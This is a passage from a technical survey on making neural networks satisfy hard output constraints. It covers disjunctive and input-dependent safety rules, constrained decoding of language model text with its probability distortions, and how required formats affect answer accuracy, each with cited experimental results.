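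CAffNet's computing time is a bigger concern. On a small optimisation problem with five outputs, three equations and five inequalities, it took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 test cases, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for HardNet and 25.7 seconds for a conventional solver. If each equation counts as two inequalities, CAffNet had 1,023 combinations to try for each case. The lite version took 0.7 seconds and gave the same results. The problem again did not meet HardNet's conditions, and HardNet broke nearly all the equations, by up to about 0.014 on average over the runs.

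Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on a harder control problem, in which the network planned ten moves at once. Each plan had 50 numbers and 80 requirements, including nonlinear equations for the robot's motion. With 500 correction steps per plan, the objective value (lower is better) over 100 starting positions was on average 1.4% above that of a conventional solver, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a network with a penalty. HardNet++'s plans still broke the motion equations by up to 0.058 and the obstacle requirement by up to 0.006. DC3 satisfied the motion equations exactly, because it computes part of the plan from them, but broke the obstacle requirement by up to 0.066.

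## Numerical requirements that contain "or" and "if"

Projection onto linear inequalities works because the admissible region is convex. An "or" between inequalities usually makes the region non-convex. An "if" between two outputs has the same effect, because "if A, then B" means "not A, or B".

### Why a gap forces a choice

Suppose a network outputs one number y that must be at most 1 or at least 3, perhaps because a motor vibrates dangerously at speeds in between. The allowed values form two intervals with a gap between them.

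Most networks are continuous functions, so their output never jumps as the input changes gradually. Suppose the set of possible inputs is connected, meaning that any input can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. If a continuous network outputs 0.5 for one input and 3.5 for another, then its output passes through every number in between as the first input changes into the second, including 2, which is inadmissible. A continuous network that always satisfies the requirement on a connected set must therefore use the same piece for all inputs. A method that uses both pieces has to make a discrete choice between them, and its output jumps when the choice changes.

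A layer that moves each raw output to the nearest admissible value switches from 1 to 3 when the raw output passes 2. A raw output of 1.9 becomes 1, and a raw output of 2.1 becomes 3.

The jump makes training harder. For raw outputs between 1 and 2, the corrected output stays at 1, so its slope is zero. If the right answer is 3.5 and the raw output is 1.5, a small change in the weights doesn't change the loss, and training gets no signal that the other piece would be better.

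Some non-convex regions, such as the free space around an obstacle, are connected, so a continuous network can reach all of them. But methods that average admissible points still fail there, because the average of a point to the left of the obstacle and a point to the right can lie inside the obstacle.

### One transformation for each alternative

*MultiplexNet* makes the choice between pieces an explicit part of the network. The developer writes the requirements as a list of alternatives, each a set of inequalities that must all hold. An output is admissible if it satisfies at least one alternative. This format is called disjunctive normal form, and a solver such as Z3 can convert other formulas into it.

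The network's output layer has a separate transformation for each alternative. The transformations use the softplus function, g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z. For a raw output r, the motor example needs two:

- "at most 1": 1 − g(−r)
- "at least 3": 3 + g(r)

When r is 0, g is 0.69 and the two results are 0.31 and 3.69. Both transformations satisfy the requirement for any r, so the program can use either one. It can't average the results, because the average of 0.31 and 3.69 is 2, which violates the requirement.

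The model learns a probability qₖ for each alternative k. *MultiplexNet* trains with the loss

*loss = Σ over alternatives of qₖ × (Lₖ + ln qₖ − ln pₖ),*

where Lₖ is the ordinary loss for the output of alternative k, and pₖ is the probability of that alternative before the model has seen the example. The two logarithms penalise the model for moving q away from p.

Suppose the correct answer is 4, r is 0, both values of p are 0.5, and Lₖ is the squared error. The errors are 13.64 for "at most 1" and 0.09 for "at least 3". If q is 0.5 for each piece, the loss is 6.87. If q is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the loss falls to 1.82. The loss changes smoothly with q, so training can shift from one piece to the other even though the output can't move smoothly between them.

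Three experiments tested MultiplexNet. In the first, a generator learned a distribution of points from 100 to 1,000 examples, and each point had to lie in one of eight boxes. MultiplexNet fitted held-out data better than both a generator without this requirement and one with a DL2 penalty, and all the points it generated lay inside the boxes.

The second experiment used groups of four handwritten digits, in which the first two digits always added up to the two-digit number formed by the last two. The network had no labels. It had to choose among the 100 possible sums, and by doing this it learned to recognise single digits with 97.5% accuracy. The results depended heavily on the random starting weights, so this figure is an average over the best five runs, which the researchers picked without using labels.

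The third experiment used photographs from 100 classes, divided into 20 groups such as trees. The network always had to give one group a high probability, even if no single class in that group had a high probability.

| Method | Class correct | Group correct | Requirement satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| network that predicts the group first | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
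| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

MultiplexNet lost little accuracy on classes and gained a little on groups. But satisfying this requirement only makes the network confident about a group, and it still predicted the wrong group for about 15% of the pictures.

The method's main weakness is the number of alternatives. If each of ten shares must be either zero or at least 0.1, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives, and with 20 shares there are about a million. The loss above needs the output of every alternative for every training example. *DeepSaDe* also points out that MultiplexNet cannot enforce requirements that depend on the input.

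### Correcting tables column by column

Another group of methods avoids listing the alternatives by correcting one number at a time. Researchers developed them for generators of synthetic tables, whose rows resemble real data, such as patient records that a hospital can't share. Without constraints, these generators often produce impossible rows, such as one where a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level is below the lowest.

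Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, added a constraint layer for linear inequalities to existing generators and called the result a constrained deep generative model, or C-DGM. As in the budget example, the compiler eliminates the later columns before training to find what their rules imply for the earlier ones. The layer then corrects the columns in order.

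On one of the six datasets, each of the five generators Stoian and colleagues tested broke at least one rule in more than 95% of its rows. The layer removed every violation and improved the quality of the data by up to 6.5%. Adding the layer only after training also brought some improvement.

*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduces the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which extends this approach to any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". When only one column is involved, each clause rules out at most one interval. For example, "at most 1 or at least 3" rules out the numbers between 1 and 3. The layer moves an inadmissible value to the nearest admissible interval end. If two ends are equally near, it moves the value up, so 2 becomes 3.

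With several columns, the compiler again eliminates the later ones first. Suppose a row has a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a value y, with these rules:

- y is at least a
- y is at most b
- y is at most 1 or at least 3

The compiler combines the first and third rules into "a is at most 1, or y is at least 3", because y must lie beyond the gap if a is above 1. Combining this with the second rule gives "a is at most 1, or b is at least 3". The first two rules also imply that a is at most b. These two rules on a and b both hold exactly when some value of y satisfies the original rules. If there are several gaps, the compiler repeats the first combination, which moves the lower limit past one gap after another.

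Suppose the generator produces a = 1.5, b = 2.5 and y = 2. The result depends on the order of the columns:

| Order | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, y | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| b, a, y | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the first order, a stays at 1.5, so b has to rise to 3, and y is set accordingly. In the second, b stays at 2.5, so a has to fall to 1. Both rows are admissible, but they use different pieces. Column order therefore helps determine which piece is used, much as label order affects the output of CCN+.

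Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the corrected row satisfies the requirements whenever they can be satisfied. Each column gets the nearest value that the rules allow, given the columns already corrected. As with the other elimination methods, the number of derived rules can grow very quickly.

They tested the layer with five generators on five datasets, each with 12 to 18 requirements. The table shows the lowest and highest violation rates among the generators. The linear layer enforced only the requirements without an "or".

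| Dataset | No layer | Linear layer | Disjunctive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| phishing websites | 7–23% | 4–9% | 0% |
| cervical cancer risk | 17–79% | 8–56% | 0% |
| loans | 7–70% | 3–82% | 0% |
| credit lines | 45–81% | 0–27% | 0% |
| house prices | 100% | 3–100% | 0% |

Adding the linear layer raised one generator's violation rate on the loan data from 70% to 82%, so enforcing some requirements can increase violations of others.

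The researchers measured how useful the synthetic data were by training six kinds of classifier on them and testing the classifiers on real data. The disjunctive layer raised the average F1 score in 19 of the 20 combinations of generator and classification dataset. The largest gain, from 0.039 to 0.253, came from a generator whose data had been almost useless, and the result varied widely between runs.

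The disjunctive layer had a higher F1 score than the linear layer in only 13 of the 20 combinations, and the other two accuracy measures showed no significant difference. The "or" requirements therefore did more to prevent impossible rows than to make the rows useful. The researchers also tried three column orders for each layer and kept the best one, a selection step that did not apply to the generators without a layer.

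A simpler way to guarantee admissible rows is to discard the inadmissible ones and generate more. This lowered the F1 score in 17 of the 20 combinations. On the house-price data, where every generated row broke a rule, this method produced no admissible rows in 24 hours. The disjunctive layer needed at most 0.22 seconds on average to generate 1,000 rows, compared with at most 0.15 seconds for the generators alone.

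### Dividing probability between separate regions

A single number has to jump across a gap, but a probability distribution can shift gradually from 90% on the lower piece to 90% on the upper piece without giving any probability to the values between them. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a numerical counterpart to semantic probabilistic layers, which handle labels. The layer starts with a density q, a curve whose area over an interval gives that interval's probability. It sets q to zero outside the admissible region and divides the rest by its total area, Z.

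Computing Z for every input would be slow, so the layer uses polynomials for q. Suppose y lies between 0 and 4, and the gap from 1 to 3 is inadmissible. For q = c₀ + c₁y + c₂y², the area over the two admissible pieces is

*Z = 2c₀ + 4c₁ + 12.67c₂.*

The numbers 2, 4 and 12.67 are the areas under 1, y and y² over the two pieces. They depend only on the requirement, so the program can compute them once before training. For each input, the network supplies the three coefficients and the layer evaluates this sum.

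A density can't be negative, so the layer builds q from squared polynomials. With q = (y − 1)², the coefficients are 1, −2 and 1, and Z is 2 − 8 + 12.67 = 6.67. The area under q is 0.33 over the lower piece and 6.33 over the upper piece, so the layer gives them probabilities of 5% and 95%.

A value drawn from the resulting distribution is admissible, and so is the most probable value, but the mean may not be. If the probability is spread evenly over both pieces, the mean is 2, in the middle of the gap.

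When there are two or more outputs, a program divides the admissible region into convex pieces, then divides those pieces into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A standard formula gives the exact integral of a polynomial over each of these. The amount of computation grows with the number of triangles, the degree of the polynomial and especially the number of outputs.

Kurscheidt and colleagues tested the layer on drone videos of people and vehicles moving around a university campus. They marked buildings and other obstacles by hand as forbidden areas. A network received five points on a path and predicted a distribution for the other positions. The log-likelihood in the table measures how much density the network assigned to the true positions, and higher is better. The forbidden share is the average probability that the network assigned to the forbidden areas.

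| Method | Log-likelihood, scene 1 | Forbidden share, scene 1 | Log-likelihood, scene 2 | Forbidden share, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algebraic layer | −2.08 | 0% | −2.09 | 0% |
| mixture of bell curves | −2.64 | 21% | −2.39 | 15% |
| DeepSeaProbLog | −3.87 | 49% | −3.61 | 36% |

The first two rows show the better of two model sizes for each scene. DeepSeaProbLog is a logic-programming system that estimates the integral by random sampling, and the researchers had to use it outside its usual purpose, so the comparison with the mixture is more informative. The layer can prevent violations and still predict better than the mixture, probably because it gets from the map where people can't walk, while the mixture has to learn this from examples.

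Integrating the most complicated polynomial on one of these maps took 17 seconds. But each prediction had only two coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that the layer would work for a robot arm with many joints. The layer also handles only straight boundaries, and because it computes the areas before training, the admissible region has to be the same for every input.

### Requirements that depend on the input

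Many safety rules have the form "if the input lies in region A, the output must lie in region B". An example is "if an obstacle is within 10 metres, the speed must be at most 5 metres per second". A program could guarantee that this rule holds by capping the speed whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres, but a car travelling at 12 metres per second would get an abrupt command to slow to 5 when it reached that distance.

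Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, make the transition gradual by blending two predictors. One, G₁, always obeys the speed limit, and the other, G₀, has no limit. The final output is

*F = (1 − s)G₁ + sG₀, with s = 1 − exp(−(d/u)ᵛ),*

where d is the distance from the input to region A, and training can choose u and v. Inside A, d and s are both 0, so only G₁ counts. Far from A, s is close to 1 and G₀ dominates.

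Suppose u is 7, v is 2, and the obstacle is 15 metres away, so d is 5. Then s is 0.4. If G₁ gives a speed of 4 and G₀ gives 12, the output is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2. As the car approaches the 10-metre limit, the output moves smoothly towards the speed G₁ gives.

Two rules whose input regions overlap need four predictors: one that obeys both rules, one for each rule alone, and one that is unconstrained. Each predictor's weight is the product of one factor per rule, which is 1 − s if the predictor obeys that rule and s if it doesn't. If the input lies in the first rule's region, s is 0 for that rule, so every predictor that doesn't obey the rule has zero weight. The remaining predictors all give outputs in the first rule's output region, and so does their weighted average if that region is convex. Where the input regions overlap, only the predictor that obeys both rules has nonzero weight.

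The proof holds for any weights of the underlying networks, so the system satisfies the rules even before training. But the proof requires convex output regions, because if B had a gap, the average of two admissible outputs could fall into it. The number of predictors can also double with each added rule, although combinations of rules that never apply together don't need a predictor.

Mell and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. It uses a very large table of scores to choose among nine advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Other researchers had trained small networks to replace the table. The safety rule forbids any advisory after which no later advisory could prevent a near-collision. A verifier had found thousands of cases in which the earlier networks broke this rule.

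The network issues the advisory with the highest score, so the rule is that an unsafe advisory must not score highest. This rule contains an "or", because at least one of the other eight advisories must score higher, and the region it defines is not convex. Mell and colleagues replaced it with a stricter rule, that an unsafe advisory must have the lowest score. The stricter rule defines a convex region and still allows any safe advisory to score highest.

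| Previous advisory | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, safe predictor | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, safe predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear of conflict | 96.87% | 96.69% | 0.22% | 0% |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | 93.89% | 94.78% | 0.20% | 0% |

The guarantee had almost no effect on accuracy. It required 30 predictors, which shared their first four layers, and increased the network from 270 to 2,880 neurons. The network is still far smaller than the original table.

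### Choosing the last layer's weights with a solver

*DeepSaDe* enforces rules about inputs without extra predictors. It uses the fact that a network's last layer is usually linear, which makes it simple enough for an SMT solver to analyse. The developer specifies a range for each input, and each training step then has four parts:

1. The program calculates the range of values that each neuron in the second-to-last layer can take.
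2. The solver looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the rules for every combination of values in those ranges, and that fit the current training examples as well as possible.
3. The program tests the resulting network on validation data and saves it if it is the best so far.
4. Ordinary training updates the earlier layers.

For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two inputs between 0 and 1 gives values between −1 and 2. A ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 2. Suppose the last layer multiplies this value by w and adds b, and the output must be at most 5. The solver then has to ensure that b and 2w + b are both at most 5.

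To enforce "a song by the Beatles must be rock or pop", the last layer needs information about who performed the song, so the program copies that input directly to the second-to-last layer.

Updating the earlier layers changes the ranges, so the guarantee does not hold until the solver has found new weights. The program therefore saves the network before the update. To save time, it first tries a few candidate weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and runs the full search only if none of them satisfies the rules.

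The calculated ranges allow for combinations of neuron values that no real input produces, so the solver may reject weights that would have been safe. The guarantee also covers only inputs within the specified ranges, which the developers took from the smallest and largest values in the training data.

They tested the method on five tasks. The comparison network used a training penalty, except on the task with four digits, where it was an ordinary network.

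| Task | Measure | DeepSaDe | Comparison network | Comparison network obeyed the rules | Training time, DeepSaDe | Training time, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| household expenses | mean squared error | 38.4 | 30.5 | 93.5% | 28 hours | 4 minutes |
| loans | correct | 80.0% | 80.2% | 100% | 7 minutes | 45 seconds |
| music genres | correct | 80.1% | 82.5% | 99.97% | 1.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
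| four digits with a sum above 10 | all digits correct | 6.6% | 23.9% | 88% | 63 hours | 54 minutes |
| sushi rankings | whole ranking correct | 11.1% | 4.1% | 100% | 4.9 hours | 5 minutes |

DeepSaDe always satisfied the requirements. Its accuracy was not significantly different on the loan and music tasks, but it was much worse on the digit task. On the sushi rankings, it did better than the penalty method, for which the researchers had set the penalty weight high enough to minimise violations.

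The music task shows why a high compliance rate on test data is weaker than a guarantee. The network trained with a penalty satisfied the Beatles rule on 99.97% of test songs. But when a verifier searched slightly altered inputs, it found violations for 42% of the songs in the dataset. In the household expenses task, it found them for 97% of the examples.

The long training times are a serious obstacle because these problems were small. The music dataset had only 793 songs with 13 attributes each. The semantic probabilistic layer looks like a better choice for rankings, which have a finite list of admissible outputs and no rule about the input. It got 20.8% of the sushi rankings completely right in its developers' tests.

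## Requirements on generated text and other sequences

Constrained decoding enforces a requirement while a language model generates text, one token at a time. Before each step, a program works out which tokens can still lead to text that meets the requirement and sets the probability of all others to zero. A constraint layer applied only to the complete output would have to rewrite finished text.

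### Masking tokens step by step

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. Suppose a program needs the state of a traffic light as a JSON object with one field, `light`, whose value is `red`, `green` or `off`. A tracker follows the text and determines what may come next.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `The` 0.7, `{"` 0.3 | `{"` 1 |
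| `{"` | `light` 0.6, `colour` 0.4 | `light` 1 |
| `{"light` | `":"` 0.9, `s` 0.1 | `":"` 1 |
| `{"light":"` | `amber` 0.5, `red` 0.3, `green` 0.1, `off` 0.1 | `red` 0.6, `green` 0.2, `off` 0.2 |
| `{"light":"red` | `"}` 0.8, `dish` 0.2 | `"}` 1 |

After the closing bracket, the tracker allows only the token that ends the text. Real vocabularies also contain shorter tokens, such as `{` or `re`, and the tracker allows these too if they begin an admissible continuation.

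The fourth row shows how the method could produce valid JSON with a wrong answer. The model gave `amber` the highest probability, but the requirement doesn't allow that value, so the output will probably be `red`.

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes masking as adding 0 to the raw score of each allowed token and −∞ to the score of every other token. Softmax then gives those other tokens a probability of exactly zero.

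For many requirements, the tracker is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next token. Each row of the table corresponds to one state. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state automaton that accepts exactly the texts containing the phrase "gets cold". Standard algorithms can combine automata with "and", "or" and "not".

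A finite automaton cannot match brackets when there is no limit on how deeply they are nested, because it would need a separate state for each depth. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, which it can use to keep a list of the brackets that are still open. It can follow a context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds texts from smaller parts and allows a part to contain another of the same kind.

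### When masking guarantees an admissible text

At least one admissible text must exist. If the text so far is the beginning of an admissible text, at least one next token can follow it in such a text. The mask allows only these tokens, so the text remains the beginning of an admissible text after every step. The model can end the text only when it is admissible, so every finished text satisfies the requirement, whatever the model's weights.

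This argument requires a tracker that detects dead ends in advance. Suppose a text must give Ana and Ben different days. Ana can come on Monday or Tuesday, but Ben can come only on Monday. A tracker that checks only whether a rule has already been broken would allow "Ana: Monday", which leaves no day for Ben. CCN+ and CASPER avoid such conflicts by deriving extra rules in advance. For a finite automaton, the program can find every state from which an admissible ending can be reached before generation starts. For harder requirements, such as the rules of sudoku, checking whether an admissible ending exists can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

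The tracker must also work with text, not only tokens, because a model can often produce the same word with different token sequences. If a ban covered only one sequence, the model could still produce the word using another.

Finally, constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the model finishes its response. OpenAI, which offers it under the name Structured Outputs, promises in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* output that matches the developer's specification only if the model does not refuse the request and nothing interrupts the response. A length limit can cut the response off in the middle of an object. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI structured outputs*, warns that a confused model can keep writing technically valid text without closing the object, until it reaches the limit.

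A tracker can prevent this by counting how many tokens remain and allowing only next tokens that leave enough room for an admissible ending. Without such a count, a program has to check whether the model finished.

Measured rates of valid output can therefore fall below 100%. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% across six models and four formats. Unfinished texts or differences between the grammar and the separate validity check could explain the remaining 8%.

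### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking guarantees that a finished text meets the requirement, but it can make improbable texts common. Suppose a model writes two tokens, and the second must be b. The first token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. Without masking, the model then writes b with probability 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b.

| Text | Model's probability | Correct probability given the requirement | Probability with masking |
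|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| bb | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

The correct probabilities come from rescaling the model's probabilities over the admissible outputs, as a semantic probabilistic layer does. Masking leaves the probabilities at the first step unchanged, because both tokens can lead to an admissible text. It then forces b after a, although the model almost never writes b there.

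The correct rule weights each token by its prospects:

*correct probability of the next token ∝ model's probability of the token × c,*

where c is the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce an admissible text. In the example, c is 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b. Masking uses 1 for every c above zero. Computing c exactly is usually impractical, because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

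Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Whenever the model started with 0, the only string the grammar allowed was 00000.

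The distortion can occur even if the model doesn't strongly favor any string. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that if a model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings, 00000 should have a probability of 1/17 under this grammar, but masking raises it to 1/2.

### Learning from earlier samples

The simplest way to get the correct probabilities is to generate texts without constraints and discard the inadmissible ones. In the two-token example, only 5.9% of texts are admissible, so this takes about 17 attempts on average. With a strict grammar and a long text, it may never produce an admissible text. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds this up by recording beginnings that cannot lead to an admissible text and excluding them from later attempts. The accepted texts still have the correct probabilities.

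Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and improves its estimates of c after each text. Suppose the first text is ab. The program now knows that masking removed 99% of the probability after a, so it sets c to 0.01 there. It has not yet explored b and still assumes that c is 1. The next text therefore starts with a with probability

*0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 0.08.*

This is now too low, but once the program has produced bb, it sets c to 0.5 after b and reaches the correct 0.15. Every text the program produces in the process is admissible. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if very long texts are sufficiently improbable.

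They tested ASAp with the language model Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. The error in the table is the squared difference between the average probability of the sampled texts and its target, summed over the problems.

| Task | Problems | Error with masking | Error with ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| programs that edit strings | 15 | 2.259 | 1.242 |
| conditions for program loops | 15 | 1.852 | 0.802 |
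| sentence structure | 6 | 0.109 | 0.159 |

ASAp's probabilities got closer to the target on the two programming tasks, but this did not always produce more correct programs. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking happened to favour the right answer and produced 363 correct samples, compared with 69 for ASAp.

ASAp also converged slowly, and some of its estimates barely improved over 2,000 samples. It suits a developer who needs many outputs for the same prompt, such as a varied set of test cases. It doesn't improve a single answer, because the first sample is the same as with ordinary masking.

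*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes a compromise between masking and ASAp. When the model picks an inadmissible token, masking goes back one step and ASAp starts again from the beginning. The paper's method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain. It takes less time than ASAp and distorts the probabilities less than masking.

### Repairing whole texts and resampling

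Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, let the model finish a text before applying the requirement. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a text r without restrictions.
2. The program scores every text that differs from r in one token. This gives a probability for each token at each position, with the rest of r fixed.
3. Treating the positions as independent, the program uses a circuit to draw an admissible text y near r.
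4. It repeats this for several texts, gives each result a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

The weight corrects for the simplification in the third step:

*weight = p(y) × p_y(r) / (p(r) × p_r(y | requirement)).*

Here p is the language model's probability, and p_r and p_y are the simplified distributions around r and y. In the two-token example, the most common raw text is aa. The third step turns it into ab 95% of the time and into bb otherwise. But bb gets a weight of 0.081 and ab only 0.0016, so the final choice strongly favours bb if any of the texts is bb. More samples make the final probabilities more accurate, but the guarantee holds for any number of samples because every text from the third step is admissible.

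The second step is expensive. A text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million variants.

On 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, a network that generates a route step by step produced a valid route 76.6% of the time and an optimal one 62.0% of the time. Sampling many routes and resampling them without the circuit raised these figures to 84.5% and 69.1%. The full method, with the circuit, reached 100% and 78.1%.

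Ahmed and colleagues also report that Llama3-8B solved every sudoku in a test with this method, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% without it. This result is weak evidence of the language model's own ability. Each puzzle had only ten empty cells, and any method that enforces the rules must find the solution if there is only one.

A more informative test required that no word from a list of profanities and slurs appear. The researchers gave Llama3-8B prompts likely to provoke toxic text and recorded how often at least one of several continuations was toxic. The rate was 38.3% without the requirement, 32.4% with masking and 28.0% with resampling. Masking removes the banned word but keeps the sentence leading up to it, whereas resampling can choose a different sentence. More than a quarter of the prompts still led to toxic text with resampling, because a text can be offensive without any listed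 word.

### Estimating the chance of success with a simpler model

Zhang and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, estimates c with a hidden Markov model, which is simpler than the language model, and multiplies the estimate by the language model's probability for each token. At every step, the hidden Markov model is in one of h hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state.

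This makes c easy to compute. The program works backwards from the last position, calculating the chance of an admissible ending for every pair of a hidden state and an automaton state. For a text of up to n tokens and an automaton with m transitions, the computing time is proportional to n × m × h².

Poor estimates distort the probabilities. If the simpler model gave c a probability of 0.02 after a and 0.4 after b, the text ab would have a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.15. Poor estimates don't affect the guarantee, because a token with no admissible continuation always gets an estimate of zero. The calculation also includes the length limit, so the text finishes within it.

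The main experiment used TULU2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues generated 5 million texts with it and used them to train a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters. The systems then had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, using given phrases, keeping to a given number of words, or both. Human raters scored the text from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements. The table shows how often the text met the requirements and how often it also scored above 3.

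| System | Continuation: met | Continuation: met and above 3 | Gap: met | Gap: met and above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, instructions only | 23% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 43% | 43% | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 57% | 56% | 36% | 24% |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 92% | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4's continuations were rated higher than Ctrl-G's on average (4.40 to 4.08), but Ctrl-G scored higher on filling gaps (3.67 to 3.44). The GPT models tested are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. The table shows that enforcement works better than instructions, but it has no row for ordinary masking, so it doesn't show how much the estimates of c add. Zhang and colleagues illustrate that difference only with an example in which a sentence had to end with "in the park". Masking attached the phrase to unrelated text, while Ctrl-G wrote a sentence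 about two people walking there.

A developer can change the requirement without retraining Ctrl-G, but a different language model needs a new hidden Markov model.

Another option is to train the language model to work well under a mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that are probable given the input and that a fixed copy of the model could use to reconstruct the input. When the program always picked the most probable allowed token, this training improved results over masking alone by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. The training does not slow generation.

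### Structured output in current services and software

The large model services offer constrained decoding mainly for JSON. The developer supplies a schema, which specifies the fields an object must have and the type of each value. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* distinguishes this feature from the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not the right fields. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a similar feature, which began as a beta in November 2025 and covers the model's answers and the arguments it passes to external tools.

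These services support only part of the JSON Schema language. Developers may have to check other requirements separately, such as a rule relating two fields. The first request with a new schema can also take longer because the service has to turn the schema into a grammar.

Developers who run their own models can use open software such as XGrammar, Outlines, llguidance or llama.cpp. Speed depends heavily on the software, which needs a new mask over the whole vocabulary at every step. It can compute the masks for all states of a finite automaton in advance. Doing this for a pushdown automaton is harder, because its stack can hold any number of open brackets. In tests reported in *Pre³* (2025), Outlines added up to several seconds per step.

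Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WGRAMMAR*, compile the fixed parts of a format in advance and fill in the rest for each request. They also replace the pushdown automaton with simpler operations that suit formats without unlimited nesting. They report that their system runs up to 250 times as fast as existing ones. *XGrammar-2* (2026) is an engine for agents, which are models that call external tools and may have to switch formats during a task.

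### Does a required format make answers worse?

Developers have long suspected that models reason less well when they must answer in a fixed format. Masking could cause this by distorting the probabilities, but the instruction to use the format could also be responsible. Lee and colleagues separated the two by giving models the same instruction with and without masking. They tested the models on mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

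For six models with freely available weights, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. If this holds generally, better sampling methods such as ASAp can recover only a small part of the loss.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, depending on the model. Masking then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy measurement), and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

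Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of models. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and Lee and colleagues also found that masking lowered its score slightly, by about 2 points. They did not test Llama-3.1-8B, whose results are the main basis for the opposite conclusion. Their data do include a similar case, the commercial model GPT-5.4 nano. On mathematics problems in XML, it lost 2.7 points from the instruction alone but 59.4 with masking, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of calculating. Masking did not harm it in JSON, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

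Some models lose no accuracy when they must follow a format. With masked JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1.6 points more accurate on average than with free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast was 4.3 points more accurate. Much of Grok's gain came from the logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have led it to work more methodically. These results come from only a few commercial models.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found much larger losses in weaker models. JSON output lowered scores by 12.2 points for GPT-4o, 28.0 for GPT-4o mini and 36.2 for a Claude Haiku model, and the losses with XML were similar. When GPT-4o mini had to answer difficult mathematics problems through a function call, its accuracy fell to 10%. The model wrote only the arguments of the call, so it could not work through the problem first. JSON mode, which let it choose the fields, lowered accuracy by 9 points, but this difference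 was not statistically significant.

This suggests letting the model reason before the format applies. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways with the six open models. In one, the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but used about twice as many tokens. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden draft before writing the formatted answer, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. The hidden draft also counts toward the length limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traces an implausibly low early score for Qwen, 27.2%, to drafts that the limit had cut short.

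## Choosing a method and what the guarantee costs

The kind of output and the form of the requirements usually narrow the choice to a few methods. These differ mainly in whether the hard computation happens once, before training, or again for every prediction.

### Methods by kind of output

In the last column of the table, "partly" means that when the layer corrects an output, part of the gradient doesn't reach the base network.

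| Output | Requirements | Method | Work before training | Work per prediction | Gradients pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
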